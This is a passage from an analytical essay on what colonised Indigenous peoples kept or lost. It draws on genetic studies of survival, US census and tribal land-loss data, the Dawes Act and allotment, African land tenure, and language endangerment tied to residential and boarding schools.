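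Even so, the figure is strong evidence against the claim that peoples usually survived contact, and correcting it by a few percentage points would not change that. The figure depends on lists of names that outsiders recorded. Chroniclers sometimes listed one people under several names, which inflates the number lost. They also never heard of peoples whom disease destroyed before any European reached them, which lowers it.

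DNA shows that many people survived the end of their society. *Recovering mitochondrial DNA lineages of extinct Amerindian nations* (Gonçalves, Parra and colleagues, 2010) reports that many Indigenous groups in eastern Brazil have vanished, but that at least 50 million Brazilians carry Indigenous maternal lineages. Mitochondrial DNA passes from mothers to their children, so it traces a single line of descent. Ten generations back, a person has up to 1,024 ancestors, and only one of them supplied this DNA. Fifty million carriers indicate very widespread Indigenous ancestry, but most of them may have only a little of it.

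Gonçalves and colleagues looked for such lineages in Queixadinha, a village on land that once belonged to the Botocudo, whom they describe as extinct. That description is open to dispute, because the Krenak, a people of a few hundred living along the Doce River, trace their descent to the Botocudo.

Farther south, *Continuity and discontinuity in Native American populations* (Tavares, Llamas and Bisso-Machado, 2026), a review of 315 genetic studies, cites evidence that Indigenous groups in southern Brazil and Uruguay retain less than 5% of the maternal genetic variation that existed before contact, so they poorly represent the people who lived there before. Some of the missing lineages survive in the surrounding population of mixed ancestry. A good part of Brazil's lost societies therefore probably did not become extinct in the strict biological sense. Nobody knows how large a part, because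 researchers would need DNA from each lost society to look for its descendants.

### Peoples reported extinct

Colonists often named one person as the last of a people. In Tasmania they chose Truganini, who died in 1876. Several thousand Aboriginal people had lived on the island when the British arrived in 1803. Within three decades, war and disease killed most of them, and the colonial government moved most of the survivors, about 200 people, to a settlement on Flinders Island. Forty-seven were still alive when it closed the settlement in 1847.

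But the Tasmanians had not died out. Sealers in Bass Strait had taken Aboriginal women to the smaller islands, many of them by force, and their children founded communities that still exist. Fanny Cochrane Smith, born on Flinders Island in 1834, had eleven children and outlived Truganini by almost thirty years. Colonists did not count such people because they recognised only those with no European ancestors as Tasmanian. In the 2021 census, about 30,000 residents of Tasmania identified as Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander, though some of them have roots on the mainland and others' claims are disputed.

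The case of the Beothuk of Newfoundland is harder to settle. European settlers cut them off from the coast, where they had found much of their food. Shanawdithit, the last Beothuk known to the colonists, died in 1829. Carr (2020), in *Evidence for the persistence of ancient Beothuk and Maritime Archaic mitochondrial DNA*, compared mitochondrial genomes from the remains of 18 Beothuk with those of living people in a public database. The ancient genomes fell into five groups. The sequence from a man named Nonosabasut exactly matches that of a living Ojibwe person. The sequence from his wife, Demasduit, differs by one letter from that of a living person who had traced his mother's line back five generations without finding a Native ancestor. In the other three groups, the closest living match differs by three to eight letters, and Carr infers that most of the ancient lineages have died out.

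A mitochondrial match does not prove descent from the Beothuk, since the Ojibwe and the Beothuk may both have inherited the sequence from an older common ancestor. The lack of a match does not rule out descent either. Santu Toney, born around 1835 to a Mi'kmaq mother, told her family that her father came from Newfoundland and belonged to a people whose Mi'kmaq name could mean the Beothuk. If he was Beothuk, Toney's descendants have Beothuk ancestry, but a mitochondrial test would miss it because mitochondrial DNA is inherited only from the mother.

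The Mi'kmaq were the neighbours most likely to have married Beothuk, yet Carr had only one modern Mi'kmaq genome to compare. In the Live Science article *Genes from 'culturally extinct' Indigenous group discovered in unsuspecting Tennessee man*, the archaeologist William Fitzhugh also pointed to the study's small sample. No living family can document descent from a Beothuk ancestor. The Beothuk ended as a people, but it is not known whether they have living descendants.

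The Paleo-Inuit, who lived in the North American Arctic for more than 4,000 years, are the most likely case of a whole population dying out after stronger newcomers arrived. Their last culture, the Dorset, disappeared about 700 years ago, soon after the Thule, the ancestors of today's Inuit, spread east from Alaska. The Thule had dog sleds, large skin boats and powerful bows, while the Dorset had no bows. In 2014, Maanasa Raghavan and colleagues analysed DNA from ancient remains across the region. They concluded that the Paleo-Inuit had lived in isolation for most of their history and that the Thule replaced them without detectable mixing.

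Most genetic studies agree that the Thule replaced the earlier people of the Arctic, but Rodriguez Luis, Palencia-Madrid and colleagues (2023), in *Bidirectional dispersals during the peopling of the North American Arctic*, argue against a complete replacement. They studied Y chromosomes, which pass from father to son, in 104 men from Siberia and Alaska and compared them with published data from Canada and Greenland. If all Inuit men descended from Thule migrants from Alaska, their lineages should be oldest and most varied in the west. But one major lineage is most diverse in Greenland, where they date its origin to 2,000 to 3,000 years ago, long before the Thule arrived. They infer that it passed from an earlier people, such as the Dorset, into the ancestors of today's Inuit. Radiocarbon dates suggest that the Dorset and Thule overlapped in parts of Arctic Canada for 50 to 200 years, long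 enough for some families to have mixed.

This argument depends on estimating a lineage's age from mutations in living men, and such estimates can be far off. DNA from the Dorset is more direct evidence, so near-total replacement remains the better-supported view. However, a small Dorset contribution, perhaps through a few men, would be easy to miss in a limited number of ancient skeletons.

The Thule may also have contributed less to the Dorset's disappearance than the dates suggest. *Sedimentary biomarkers and bone specimens reveal a history of prehistoric occupation*, a study of Somerset Island in Arctic Canada, dates the decline of Dorset settlement in the High Arctic to between about 750 and 1250, and the arrival of the Thule to around 1200. The Dorset were therefore already in decline when the Thule arrived. The Thule may have eliminated a population that was declining for other reasons,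 or they may simply have moved into land that was emptying.

The extinction of a very small group can be more certain. Hamilton and colleagues list five surviving Akuntsu, four Juma and a single man, known as Tanaru after the territory where he lived alone. He was the last of his people and died in 2022. Three other peoples in the same records, the Arikapú, the Aruá and the Karipuna of Rondônia, apparently recovered from fewer than ten members each.

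Well-documented cases of biological extinction are thus rare, and some of the most famous examples turn out to be wrong or unproven. This is only weak evidence that biological extinction was rare. Historians can argue over the Beothuk because colonists wrote down their names and archaeologists kept their bones. Hundreds of small groups, such as a forest band of forty people struck by measles in 1650, could have died out without leaving either kind of evidence.

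### The Native population of the United States

The Native population of the United States reached its lowest point around 1900, about the same time as the Māori population of New Zealand. The 1900 census counted about 237,000 American Indians, not including Alaska. Census figures from 1960 onwards include Alaska Natives, and since 2000 people have been able to report more than one race.

| Census | American Indian or Alaska Native only (millions) | Alone or with another race (millions) |
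|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.24 | – |
| 1960 | 0.55 | – |
| 1970 | 0.83 | – |
| 1980 | 1.42 | – |
| 1990 | 1.96 | – |
| 2000 | 2.48 | 4.12 |
| 2010 | 2.93 | 5.22 |
| 2020 | 3.73 | 9.67 |

At face value, the population has grown about sixteenfold since 1900, or about fortyfold counting people who also report another race. Births cannot explain all of this growth. The total rose by 72% between 1970 and 1980, or 5.6% a year, and the broader total rose by 85% between 2010 and 2020, or 6.4% a year. Among Brazil's recovering groups, where women commonly have large families, the typical rate was about 4% a year.

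The rest of the increase came from changes in who counted as Native. In 1900, census takers decided a person's race, often by appearance. From 1960, people increasingly filled in the form themselves, and many who had passed as white or been recorded as white began to report that they were Indian. The 2020 form asked for more detail and included "Aztec" and "Mayan" among its examples, which encouraged people with Indigenous roots in Latin America to report that they were Native. Their ancestors were not among those counted in 1900.

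A rough calculation suggests how much of the growth is demographic. Had the population of 1960 grown by 2% a year, it would have reached 1.8 million by 2020, and at 2.5% it would have reached 2.4 million. On those assumptions, births account for half to two-thirds of the 3.7 million people who reported only a Native identity. The census accepts people's own answers, and the rest are not necessarily mistaken. Someone who first mentions a Cherokee grandmother at fifty may be correcting an old omission, though a neighbour with the same family story may have no Cherokee ancestor.

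Other errors made the counts too low. Census takers in 1900 missed people in remote places, so the low point was probably a little higher than recorded. The Census Bureau estimated that its 2020 count missed more than 5% of the Native people living on reservations, including some of those with the closest ties to a Native nation. The 2020 national total is still probably too high as a measure of recovery by descent.

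Ancestry estimates do not resolve the matter. Putterman and Weil attribute about 3% of US ancestry to the country's Indigenous peoples, including those of Alaska and Hawaii. In the 2000 census, only about 1.5% of respondents reported being wholly or partly American Indian or Alaska Native. Either many people with Native ancestors did not report them or Putterman and Weil's estimate is too high. The recovery itself is still real, since even the lowest projection above is more than seven times the 1900 count.

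### How the survivors lived

Population records can show that people had children but not under what conditions. In mixed Caribbean populations, Indigenous lineages are far more common in DNA inherited from mothers than in DNA inherited from fathers. Putterman and Weil conclude that Indigenous men were largely unable to have children, while Indigenous women had children with European and African men. DNA cannot show whether a child was conceived in marriage or by rape, or whether the household was free or enslaved. The table of regions counts all of these children equally as descendants.

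A headcount can also rise while people's lives get worse. Any count in the 1830s would have included the Aboriginal people on Flinders Island as survivors, although the government had taken them from their country and would not let them go home. In Brazil, Hamilton and colleagues warn that rapidly growing groups still face illegal logging and mining, poor health and the loss of their elders' knowledge. They also found no significant effect of closeness to towns and major roads on how fast groups recovered, so a village that still controlled its forest could have grown at the same rate as one beside a highway.

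## Land records: how much was lost and by what means

The Native population of the United States is many times larger than it was in 1900, but Native nations still own only a small fraction of the land they once lived on. This loss of land is unusually well recorded because the United States took most of it by written treaty and then surveyed, sold and taxed it.

### Tribal land before and after

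In *Effects of land dispossession and forced migration on Indigenous peoples* (2021), Farrell, Burow and colleagues compared each tribe's earliest documented location with its present land in the United States, excluding Alaska and Hawaii. The earliest documented location was often the land the tribe held just before its last forced move in the nineteenth century. They drew these locations from treaties, the government's schedule of land cessions, the files of a commission that heard tribes' claims between 1946 and 1978, and tribes' own publications and archives, and checked them against maps from Native Land Digital, an Indigenous-led group. For present land, they used Census Bureau boundaries of reservations and similar areas. They matched the two sets by hand, accounting for many variations in tribal names, and obtained 616,157 records.

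Tribes had a documented presence on 7,011,450 square kilometres in the earlier period, roughly nine-tenths of the land in the contiguous United States. Today they have a recognised presence on 426,598 square kilometres, 93.9% less.

The better-known figure from the same paper is 98.9%. The University of Michigan's *Loss of historical lands leaves Indigenous nations in the US more vulnerable* (2021) presents it as the share of their land base that Indigenous nations have lost, without explaining that it counts a place several times if several tribes lived there. Suppose that three tribes once farmed, hunted and fished in a county of 1,000 square kilometres. Today one of them has a reservation of 60 square kilometres there, and the other two have nothing.

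| How the land is counted | Then (km²) | Now (km²) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each place once | 1,000 | 60 | 94% |
| Each place once per tribe | 3,000 | 60 | 98% |

In the data, counting land once for each tribe that lost it gives a total of 54,919,152 square kilometres, so the average place had nearly eight tribes, living there at the same time or in different periods. This total is useful because two peoples who share a hunting ground both suffer when they lose it. The share of the country that changed hands is 93.9%.

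Of the tribes with a documented historical location, 42.1% have no land today that the federal government or a state recognises. Some of these tribes joined others and some still exist without recognition, so this figure is not a rate of extinction. Among tribes that do have land, the average holding is 2.6% of the earlier area and the median is 0.4%. A few large reservations pull the average up. The Navajo Nation's reservation covers more than 60,000 square kilometres, roughly 15% of all the present-day land in the data. Including the landless tribes would lower the average to about 1.5%.

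Many tribes also ended up far from home. One of the longest moves took Modoc people 2,565 kilometres, from the Klamath Basin on the border of California and Oregon to Oklahoma. Farrell and colleagues measured the distance from every part of a tribe's old land to every part of its present land, and found an average of 239 kilometres and a median of 131. These figures are not the lengths of actual journeys, because a tribe that kept one corner of its territory and never moved would still have a distance above zero.

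Tribes' land today gets about 23% less rain and snow than their old land and has nearly two more days a year above 100°F (38°C). It is also less likely to lie over oil and gas. But it is lower and less rugged, which should make it easier to farm, although that helps little when a tribe has lost nearly all its fields.

### Whole counties and Oklahoma

Farrell and colleagues measured past and present land differently. They credited a tribe with the whole of any county where it once had territory, partly because many peoples moved with the seasons and had no fixed borders. For present land, they used exact boundaries. Western counties can be enormous. San Bernardino County in California is larger than Switzerland, and a tribe that lived in one of its valleys would be credited with all of it. By this method, the tribes that still have land lost an average of 215,308 square kilometres each, more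 than the area of the island of Great Britain. That is hard to believe of the average tribe, although some peoples of the Great Plains did range that widely.

Crediting tribes with more land than they used inflates the losses of individual tribes more than the national total, because land that one tribe did not use often belonged to a neighbour. A tribe that used only half of the area credited to it has kept twice the share that the data show.

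The present-day figure is too high for a different reason. Its boundaries include much land that tribes do not own. In Oklahoma, the Census Bureau draws "tribal statistical areas" around former reservations, most of which passed to other owners about a century ago. The Bureau of Indian Affairs' *BIA AIAN Tribal Statistical Areas* (2025) describes the Oklahoma areas as historic depictions. Outsiders also own many plots inside reservations in other states. The Indian Land Tenure Foundation's *Land Tenure Issues* reports 56 million acres of Indian-owned reservation land, which the federal government holds in trust. That is about 227,000 square kilometres, roughly half of what Farrell and colleagues count.

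The table below shows how much these two problems could matter. Halving the historical area is an arbitrary correction, but a severe one.

| Historical area | Present area | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| As published | As published | 93.9% |
| As published | Trust land only | 96.8% |
| Half as large | As published | 87.8% |
| Half as large | Trust land only | 93.5% |

Even the lowest figure is nearly nine-tenths, and the two corrections almost cancel out when both apply. In all four rows, the historical map still leaves out peoples who died out or scattered before anyone wrote down where they lived.

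### Treaties and removal

Central Michigan University's *A Brief History of Land Transfers* recounts that Europeans claimed land in North America because they had "discovered" it, but soon found that its inhabitants already claimed it. Colonial governments and later the United States therefore acquired much of it by treaty. American law let a tribe sell only to the government, and the lack of other lawful buyers kept prices low. In a typical treaty, a tribe ceded a large area in return for money, goods and a promise that it could keep a smaller area, its reservation.

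Tribes had more bargaining power in the early decades. Allen and Leonard (2024) argue in *Late Homesteading* that before about 1870 the United States made treaties because it was too weak to confiscate the land, and that several Great Plains peoples secured very large reservations as a result. After the Civil War, the military balance shifted towards the government, railways raised land values, and settlers pressed for more land. When tribes refused to renegotiate, officials obtained signatures under duress, changed treaties without consent, or ignored treaties that the Senate had never ratified.

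An 1868 treaty guaranteed the Lakota a reservation covering what is now western South Dakota and required the consent of three-quarters of their adult men for any further cession. After prospectors found gold in the Black Hills, Congress took the hills in 1877 with the signatures of about a tenth of the men. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled that the United States owed the Sioux compensation but did not return the land, and the Sioux nations have refused the money.

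Allen and Leonard think the government anticipated this kind of lawsuit and used settlers to make its seizures permanent. A homesteader could get land without paying the purchase price by living on it for five years, building a house and farming. Of the 1.27 million homesteads in their data from 16 western states, 63% date from after 1895, when the government no longer needed settlers to hold the West against armed rivals. These later homesteads clustered on land to which the government's title was doubtful. A buyer would be reluctant to pay $1.25 an acre for land that a court might give back, but a family that got it free would settle there and be hard to remove. The same pattern could have arisen without a government plan if the land that Congress opened last was also the poorest.

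Removal went further than cession because the people had to leave. The Cherokee and the Creeks tried to prevent it by law. According to ICT's *How US allotment policy devastated native lands*, both nations prohibited village leaders from selling land without the national council's permission, and tribal authorities executed some prominent men who broke this rule. In 1835 a small group of Cherokee signed a removal treaty against the wishes of their government, and the Senate ratified it anyway. Soldiers then forced about 16,000 Cherokee to move to what is now Oklahoma, and perhaps 4,000 died. The survivors adopted a new constitution in 1839 and ran their own courts and schools for two more generations.

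Treaties and removal account for most of the land lost. The Indian Land Tenure Foundation's *Land Tenure History* reports that Indian land holdings had fallen to 138 million acres (about 560,000 square kilometres) by 1887, which is 8% of the historical area in Farrell and colleagues' data.

### Allotment

While a nation owned its land jointly, no member could sell a field to an outsider or lose it to a bank. Allotment removed that protection by dividing the land into private plots. *Property Rights without Transfer Rights* (Dippel, Frye and Leonard, 2020) describes an alliance between reformers, who believed that private farms would assimilate Indians, and speculators and western politicians, who wanted the land. Allotment was also meant to weaken tribes as political bodies. President Theodore Roosevelt called the policy "a mighty pulverizing engine to break up the tribal mass".

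The main law was the General Allotment Act of 1887, usually called the Dawes Act after the senator who wrote it. The text in the National Archives' *Dawes Act (1887)* sets out the following procedure:

1. The president chose a reservation and ordered a survey.
2. Agents gave 160 acres to each head of a family, 80 to each single adult or orphan, and 40 to each other child. They gave more where the land was fit only for grazing.
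3. The United States held each plot in trust for 25 years. The owner could farm it, but any contract to sell it was void.
4. The government could buy the land left over, the "surplus", and pass it to settlers in tracts of up to 160 acres. It kept the purchase money for the tribe at 3% interest, and Congress could spend it on the tribe's "education and civilization".
5. Once the plots had been handed out, their owners came under the laws of the state or territory.
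6. When the trust ended, the owner received a fee patent, a full title to land that the owner could now sell and the county could tax.

The formula alone could turn most of a reservation into surplus. On a hypothetical reservation of 1,000,000 acres with 600 married couples, 300 single adults and 1,500 children with living parents, the husbands would get 96,000 acres, the single adults 24,000 and the children 60,000. Wives would get nothing under the original rules. These allotments total 180,000 acres and leave 820,000 as surplus, before any allotted land is lost through sale or unpaid taxes. The Act required the tribe to agree to the sale of surplus land, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1903 that Congress could dispose of tribal land without the tribe's consent, even where a treaty required it.

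About 60 million acres of surplus land passed to outsiders between 1887 and 1934, according to the Indian Land Tenure Foundation. The Native Lands Advocacy Project's *The General Allotment Act of 1887 Crippled Native Agriculture for Generations* explains that some of this land was removed from the reservations and some stayed within their boundaries under new owners. Another 30 million acres were lost through forced sales and other takings, including those under the Burke Act of 1906, which let officials end the trust early for owners they judged "competent". The total of 90 million acres is the figure historians usually cite, and it matches the fall in Native holdings from 138 million acres to 48 million. The National Library of Medicine's *U.S. subdivides reservation land; sells off surplus* gives a slightly lower total of more than 86 million acres.

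McMillen (2025), in *I Didn't Know That a Patent Was a Dangerous Thing*, explains how people lost their plots after receiving patents, which ended the trust on the land and made the owner liable for property tax. The Indian Office, the federal agency that managed reservations, granted over 32,000 patents covering 4.2 million acres from 1906 to 1920. It issued about 10,000 of them without the recipients' consent. Owners with little cash mortgaged the land to pay the tax, fell behind on the mortgage while more tax came due, and then sold the plot or lost it in a tax sale. Tsomah, a Kiowa woman, testified in 1928 that she had not wanted her patent but thought she had to take it. She could not pay the tax, owed other debts, and sold her land.

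In 1908 the Indian Office found that 60% of the people with fee patents had already lost their land. That year, Congress removed the restrictions on sale from many plots in Oklahoma. Verified News Network's *In Oklahoma, theft of Indigenous land was swift and relentless following statehood* lists those affected as white people who had married into a tribe, freedmen (people the tribes had enslaved, and their descendants), and tribal citizens recorded as having less than half Indian ancestry.

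Three Coeur d'Alene landowners in Idaho refused to pay the tax, and in 1923 an appeals court largely agreed that the government could not take away their exemption without their consent. The ruling helped few others. According to McMillen, Charles Burke, the commissioner of Indian affairs, argued that anyone who had accepted a patent and then mortgaged or sold the land had waived their rights. This excluded most of the people who had already lost their land.

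Congress ended allotment in 1934 and extended the trust on the remaining plots indefinitely. That stopped most sales, but each generation of heirs inherited smaller shares in the same undivided plot. In 2007 one 80-acre plot on the Lac Courte Oreilles reservation in Wisconsin had 2,285 owners. If split equally, each share would be about 140 square metres. Nobody could use the land without the consent of a majority. Partly for this reason, according to the Indian Land Tenure Foundation, non-Indian ranchers now lease the vast majority of reservation farmland. Ownership records list such land as Native even though someone else is using it.

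The trust may also have kept owners poor. Dippel and colleagues compared trust plots with neighbouring fee plots in satellite images from 1974 to 2012 and found more farming and building on the fee plots. They attribute the gap to divided inheritance and to credit, since banks do not lend against land they cannot seize. They roughly estimate that full title adds between $973 and $4,765 to the value of an acre. But seizure by lenders was also one way people like Tsomah lost their land. The satellite images show how intensively people use a plot, but not whether the original owner's family still has it.

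### Land in African colonies

In much of colonial Africa, people lost their states but kept their farmland. Britain exiled the king of Asante, in what is now Ghana, in 1896 and annexed his kingdom a few years later. African farmers in the Gold Coast, as the British called the colony, still kept most of the farmland. They planted so much cocoa that by 1911 the colony was the world's largest producer.

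West Africans kept their land partly through politics. In 1897 the Gold Coast's colonial government proposed a law that would have given it control over land it regarded as unused. Coastal chiefs and lawyers formed the Aborigines' Rights Protection Society and sent a delegation to London, and the government dropped the bill. In Nigeria, British officials refused to give the soap manufacturer William Lever the large palm plantations he wanted, so he went to the Belgian Congo instead. Europeans also had less reason to take land in West Africa. Few wanted to settle there because malaria killed many of them, and merchants and tax collectors could profit from African farms without owning them.

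Europeans came to Kenya and South Africa to farm. In Kenya, the British moved the Maasai out of much of the Rift Valley under agreements of 1904 and 1911 and reserved the highlands for white settlers. In South Africa, whites had already taken most of the land by conquest when the Natives Land Act of 1913 barred most Africans from buying or renting land outside small reserves.

| Colony | Land reserved for Europeans or closed to most African buyers |
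|---|---|
| Gold Coast | Very little, apart from mining concessions |
| Kenya | About 5% |
| Southern Rhodesia (now Zimbabwe), 1930 | About 50% |
| South Africa, 1913 | About 93% |
| South Africa, after 1936 | About 87% |

These figures are rough shares of total area. Settlers held about 5% of Kenya, but they held a much larger share of its good farmland, since most of the country is too dry for reliable crops. South Africa's 93% includes near-desert and white-owned farms where many Africans lived as tenants or labourers. Even so, Africans were about two-thirds of South Africa's population in 1913, so a people can lose most of its land while remaining the majority, and this loss would not appear in population records.

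Present-day figures are consistent with Africans having kept much of the continent's land. *The status of land tenure and governance* (2026), a report by the UN's food agency (FAO) and two partner organisations, ILC and CIRAD, estimates that 73% of land in sub-Saharan Africa is under customary tenure, meaning people hold it by local rules. Only 1% has formal recognition as customary land, and states legally own most of the rest. A village may have farmed the same land throughout the colonial period without ever having a title to it.

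But some land returned to Africans after independence, so the 73% does not measure how much land colonisers left alone. In Kenya, for example, the new government bought out many settlers in the 1960s. The records are also poor. In a 2022 assessment of whether countries publish usable data on land tenure, only four of the 23 African countries received any credit.

### What communities own today

FAO, ILC and CIRAD estimate that Indigenous peoples and other customary holders occupy 5.5 billion hectares, or 42% of the world's land. These holders have documented ownership of about a billion hectares, or 8% of the world's land. They have more limited rights to use another 13%, and governments do not recognise their claims to the remaining 21%. The 8% is the latest estimate of legal ownership, and it includes land owned by communities that are not Indigenous, so the share that Indigenous peoples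 own must be lower.

The Rights and Resources Initiative's *Who Owns the World's Land?* gives a higher figure for 2020, at more than 11% for Indigenous, Afro-descendant and local communities together. Much of the difference may come from China, where the Initiative counts collectively owned forest and pasture, covering nearly half the country, as community land. This land would make up three or four percentage points of the world total, and the two estimates would be close without it. Because it belongs to Chinese village collectives, it is a poor guide to how much land colonised peoples have kept.

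Communities have been gaining rights to forests. The Rights and Resources Initiative's *Running Out of Time* (2026) covers 61 countries with 91% of the world's forests. It finds that communities own, or have other legal rights to, 16% of the forest area, up from 13.7% in 2017.

Neither kind of figure can be turned into a rate of loss, because nobody has a worldwide map of land ownership before contact. Total area can also mislead. According to FAO's *New global report highlights slow progress in expanding secure land tenure* (2026), 30% of the customary land that researchers have mapped lies in North America and Europe, including large parts of Russia, and much of that land is too cold to farm. A lack of documents does not always mean insecure ownership, since in the United States a document, the fee patent, often exposed owners to losing their land.

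### Land without self-government, and the reverse

Dispossession and loss of self-government are separate outcomes, so a count of one does not measure the other. Asante farmers kept their land under a foreign governor, while the Cherokee rebuilt their government after losing their homeland. Recovering one also does not guarantee recovering the other. In the 1950s and 1960s, Congress withdrew recognition from 109 tribes and removed more than 1.3 million acres from trust. The Klamath Tribes of Oregon later regained recognition but, according to the Indian Land Tenure Foundation, have yet to recover their land.

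Loss of land and loss of self-government still affect each other. The Red Lake Band of Chippewa in Minnesota avoided allotment and controls all the land in its reservation, so it can decide who may live there. On reservations where outsiders own many of the plots, tribal, county, state and federal authorities dispute who may tax or regulate what. Sometimes the government took both land and self-government at once. The Cherokee, Creeks, Choctaw, Chickasaw and Seminole were at first exempt from the Dawes Act, but later laws divided their land and abolished their tribal governments, according to the National Archives. Elsewhere the two losses again did not coincide. The East India Company took over Bengal's land tax while most cultivators stayed on their fields, and Māori lost much of their land under a treaty that had guaranteed it.

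In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had never abolished the Muscogee (Creek) reservation in Oklahoma, which includes most of Tulsa. The state therefore lost the power to prosecute Native people for major crimes there, and federal and tribal courts took over the cases. The ruling did not change who owned the land.

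## Language and schooling records: what survivors could pass on

A language lasts only if adults pass it on to children, and a gap of one or two generations can end it while the people who spoke it still marry and own land. By contrast, the Muscogee reservation still existed in law more than a century after officials stopped treating it as one.

Linguists judge whether a language is endangered mainly by whether children still learn it at home. The number of speakers is a poor guide. Domari, a language of the Middle East, has over a quarter of a million speakers but is endangered because too few children are learning it. Neko and Mato, in Papua New Guinea, have only hundreds of speakers in a few villages but are not considered endangered.

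### Languages that children no longer learn

These examples come from Bromham, Dinnage and colleagues (2021), in *Global predictors of language endangerment and the future of linguistic diversity*, who studied 6,511 languages, over 90% of those spoken in the world. They describe languages at risk in four stages:

- Threatened: the language is losing first-language speakers.
- Endangered: adults speak it, but no children are learning it.
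- Critically endangered: only elderly people speak it.
- Sleeping: nobody alive learned it as a first language.

By this scale, 37% of the languages, or about 2,400, are threatened or worse, and about 300 of these are already sleeping. The greatest losses so far have been in Australia, South America and the United States, where settlers also took most of the land.

Newer counts are somewhat higher. Ethnologue, a catalogue of the world's languages, listed about 7,160 living languages in 2025 and classed roughly 44% of them as endangered. Ethnologue uses a different list of languages and often revises its ratings, so the gap between the two figures does not measure a decline since 2021.

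Bromham and colleagues used each language's number of speakers and the age structure of the population to estimate when its last first-language speakers would die. They predict that the rate of language loss will at least triple within 40 years, and that at least 1,500 languages will fall out of use by the end of the century. The forecast assumes that nobody intervenes, but it is cautious in treating every language that children now learn as safe.

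### Neighbours, roads and schools

Bromham and colleagues also tested 51 possible predictors of endangerment, from climate to education policy. They selected predictors using part of the data, checked them on the rest, and corrected for the tendency of related or neighbouring languages to be similarly endangered. Five factors predicted endangerment worldwide. Languages were more endangered if they had few first-language speakers, if many nearby languages were endangered, if the area had more roads, and if people in the country spent more years in school. They were less endangered if they bordered many other languages.

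The last result counts against the idea that contact itself destroys languages. People who trade with and marry their neighbours often speak several languages and keep their own. Nor did isolation protect languages, since those on islands or in rugged country were no safer than others. But the study defined contact as living beside speakers of other indigenous languages. It excluded nine world languages, including English and Spanish, and tested their effect separately, by whether a country had made them official. The finding therefore does not show that contact with more capable newcomers is harmless. It suggests that the danger lies in what newcomers do, such as building schools that teach only in their own language.

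National income did not predict endangerment once the researchers had allowed for the other factors, which suggests that roads and schooling are not simply signs of a richer country. *Language endangerment*, a later review, compares them with related measures, including population density and life expectancy, and finds that only roads and schooling keep a worldwide association after the same kind of correction. Roads may bring in traders and officials who use the national language, and they let young people leave for work in town.

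The full model explains 34% of the variation in language endangerment. Past events may account for much of the rest, because the data describe present conditions. Bromham and colleagues point out that such data cannot capture massacres, punishments for speaking a language or the removal of children from their parents. Their schooling figures are also national averages, which may differ greatly from a particular minority's experience. Evidence of how schools stopped languages from being passed on has to come from the schools' own records.

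### Residential and boarding schools

Canada's residential schools operated from the nineteenth century until the 1990s. The federal government paid for them, and churches ran most of them. About 150,000 children attended, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Truth and Reconciliation Commission*. Thousands of former students sued, and the settlement, which covered 139 schools, created the Truth and Reconciliation Commission of Canada. The commission spent six years gathering evidence and heard from more than 6,000 witnesses, most of them former students, many of whom described physical and sexual abuse. Its report, *Honouring the Truth, Reconciling for the Future* (2015), describes how children were taken from their families, "forcibly if necessary", and kept in the schools for much of their childhood.

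The commission identified about 3,200 deaths. In *New details about missing children in TRC final report*, Babych (2015) reported that the commission's chair, Murray Sinclair, believed the toll might be as high as 6,000 because the government had stopped recording deaths. These figures are about 2% and 4% of the children who attended. Neither is a complete measure, since schools sent some sick children home to die.

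According to The Tyee (2025), the commission showed that thousands of children at the schools died and that officials repeatedly ignored warnings about conditions. Some people deny that the schools were so deadly, citing doubts about radar surveys that have detected possible graves near several of them since 2021. Those doubts do not weaken the commission's count, which it published six years before the first of these surveys drew wide attention.

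In the United States, the federal government investigated its own schools much later. The U.S. Department of the Interior's *Federal Indian Boarding School Initiative Investigative Report* (2024) is the second of two volumes. It lists 417 federal schools in 37 states or territories, up from 408 in the first volume (2022), and 1,025 other institutions that had similar aims but did not meet its definition. It confirms at least 973 deaths, almost twice the first volume's count of about 500. Anchorage Daily News' *At least 31 Alaska Native children died in federal boarding schools* (2024) reports that the deaths occurred between 1819 and 1969 and that the department acknowledges the true number is greater. In December 2024, The Washington Post counted 3,104 deaths, more than three times the department's figure, because its reporters searched more records. The official figure is therefore best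 read as a minimum.

No one knows how many children attended the American schools, so the share who died cannot be calculated. Even the highest Canadian estimate implies that about 96% of students left school alive. Judged by deaths alone, the schools would look like a small event beside the epidemics, but officials set them up to produce adults who no longer belonged to a separate people, not to kill children. PressProgress' *5 shameful truths we now know about Canada's residential school history* quotes the commission's conclusion that Canadian policy aimed "to eliminate Aboriginal governments" and to end the treaties.

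Inuit children in the Canadian Arctic had learned by watching adults hunt, sew and make tools, Loggie (2025) writes in *Inuktut Vitality as a Protective Factor of Suicide Risk among Nunavut Inuit*. From the middle of the twentieth century, the government sent them, often by force, to distant schools and hostels that taught in English. Many came home unable to speak with their elders, unsure of their duties to relatives and without the skills to live on the land.

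Language loss could continue after the schools closed. Suppose that a third of the children in a community lose their language at school. Suppose also that people marry without regard to language, and that couples speak it at home only if both partners know it. Two-thirds of the adults still speak the language, but only 44% of their children will learn it (two-thirds times two-thirds). The share falls to 20% among the grandchildren and 4% among the great-grandchildren, although no later child goes to such a school. Real families are less rigid, and a grandmother can teach the language when a parent cannot. Still, the example shows how schools that reached only a minority could eventually end the use of a language.

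A large population gave a language some protection. *Indian boarding school investigation puts billion-dollar figure on genocidal policy* (2024) reports that 135 of the deaths the Interior Department documented at boarding schools were of Navajo children, more than from any other tribe. Yet Navajo has by far the most speakers of any Native language in the United States. The Navajo also kept the country's largest reservation, where children could come home to a community that used the language every day.

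### Youth suicide in British Columbia

School records show what officials tried to destroy, but not how much its loss harmed later generations. The best-known attempt to measure that harm is Chandler and Lalonde's *Cultural Continuity as a Hedge Against Suicide in Canada's First Nations* (1998). They reasoned that young people are at greater risk of suicide if they cannot see themselves as connected to a past and a future, and that a community's culture helps provide this connection.

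To test the idea, they matched coroners' records of suicides in British Columbia from 1987 to 1992 to 196 First Nations communities, known as bands. The annual suicide rate for Native people aged 15 to 24 was 108 per 100,000, compared with 24 for everyone of that age in the province. They then checked each community for six markers of what they called cultural continuity.

| Marker | Share of Native youth living with it | Suicides per 100,000 with it | Suicides per 100,000 without it |
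|---|---|---|---|
| Self-government | 12% | 18 | 121 |
| Early land claims | 64% | 87 | 147 |
| Most pupils in band-run schools | 22% | 71 | 116 |
| Some control of health services | 46% | 89 | 125 |
| Cultural facilities | 62% | 99 | 129 |
| Control of police and fire services | 62% | 99 | 124 |

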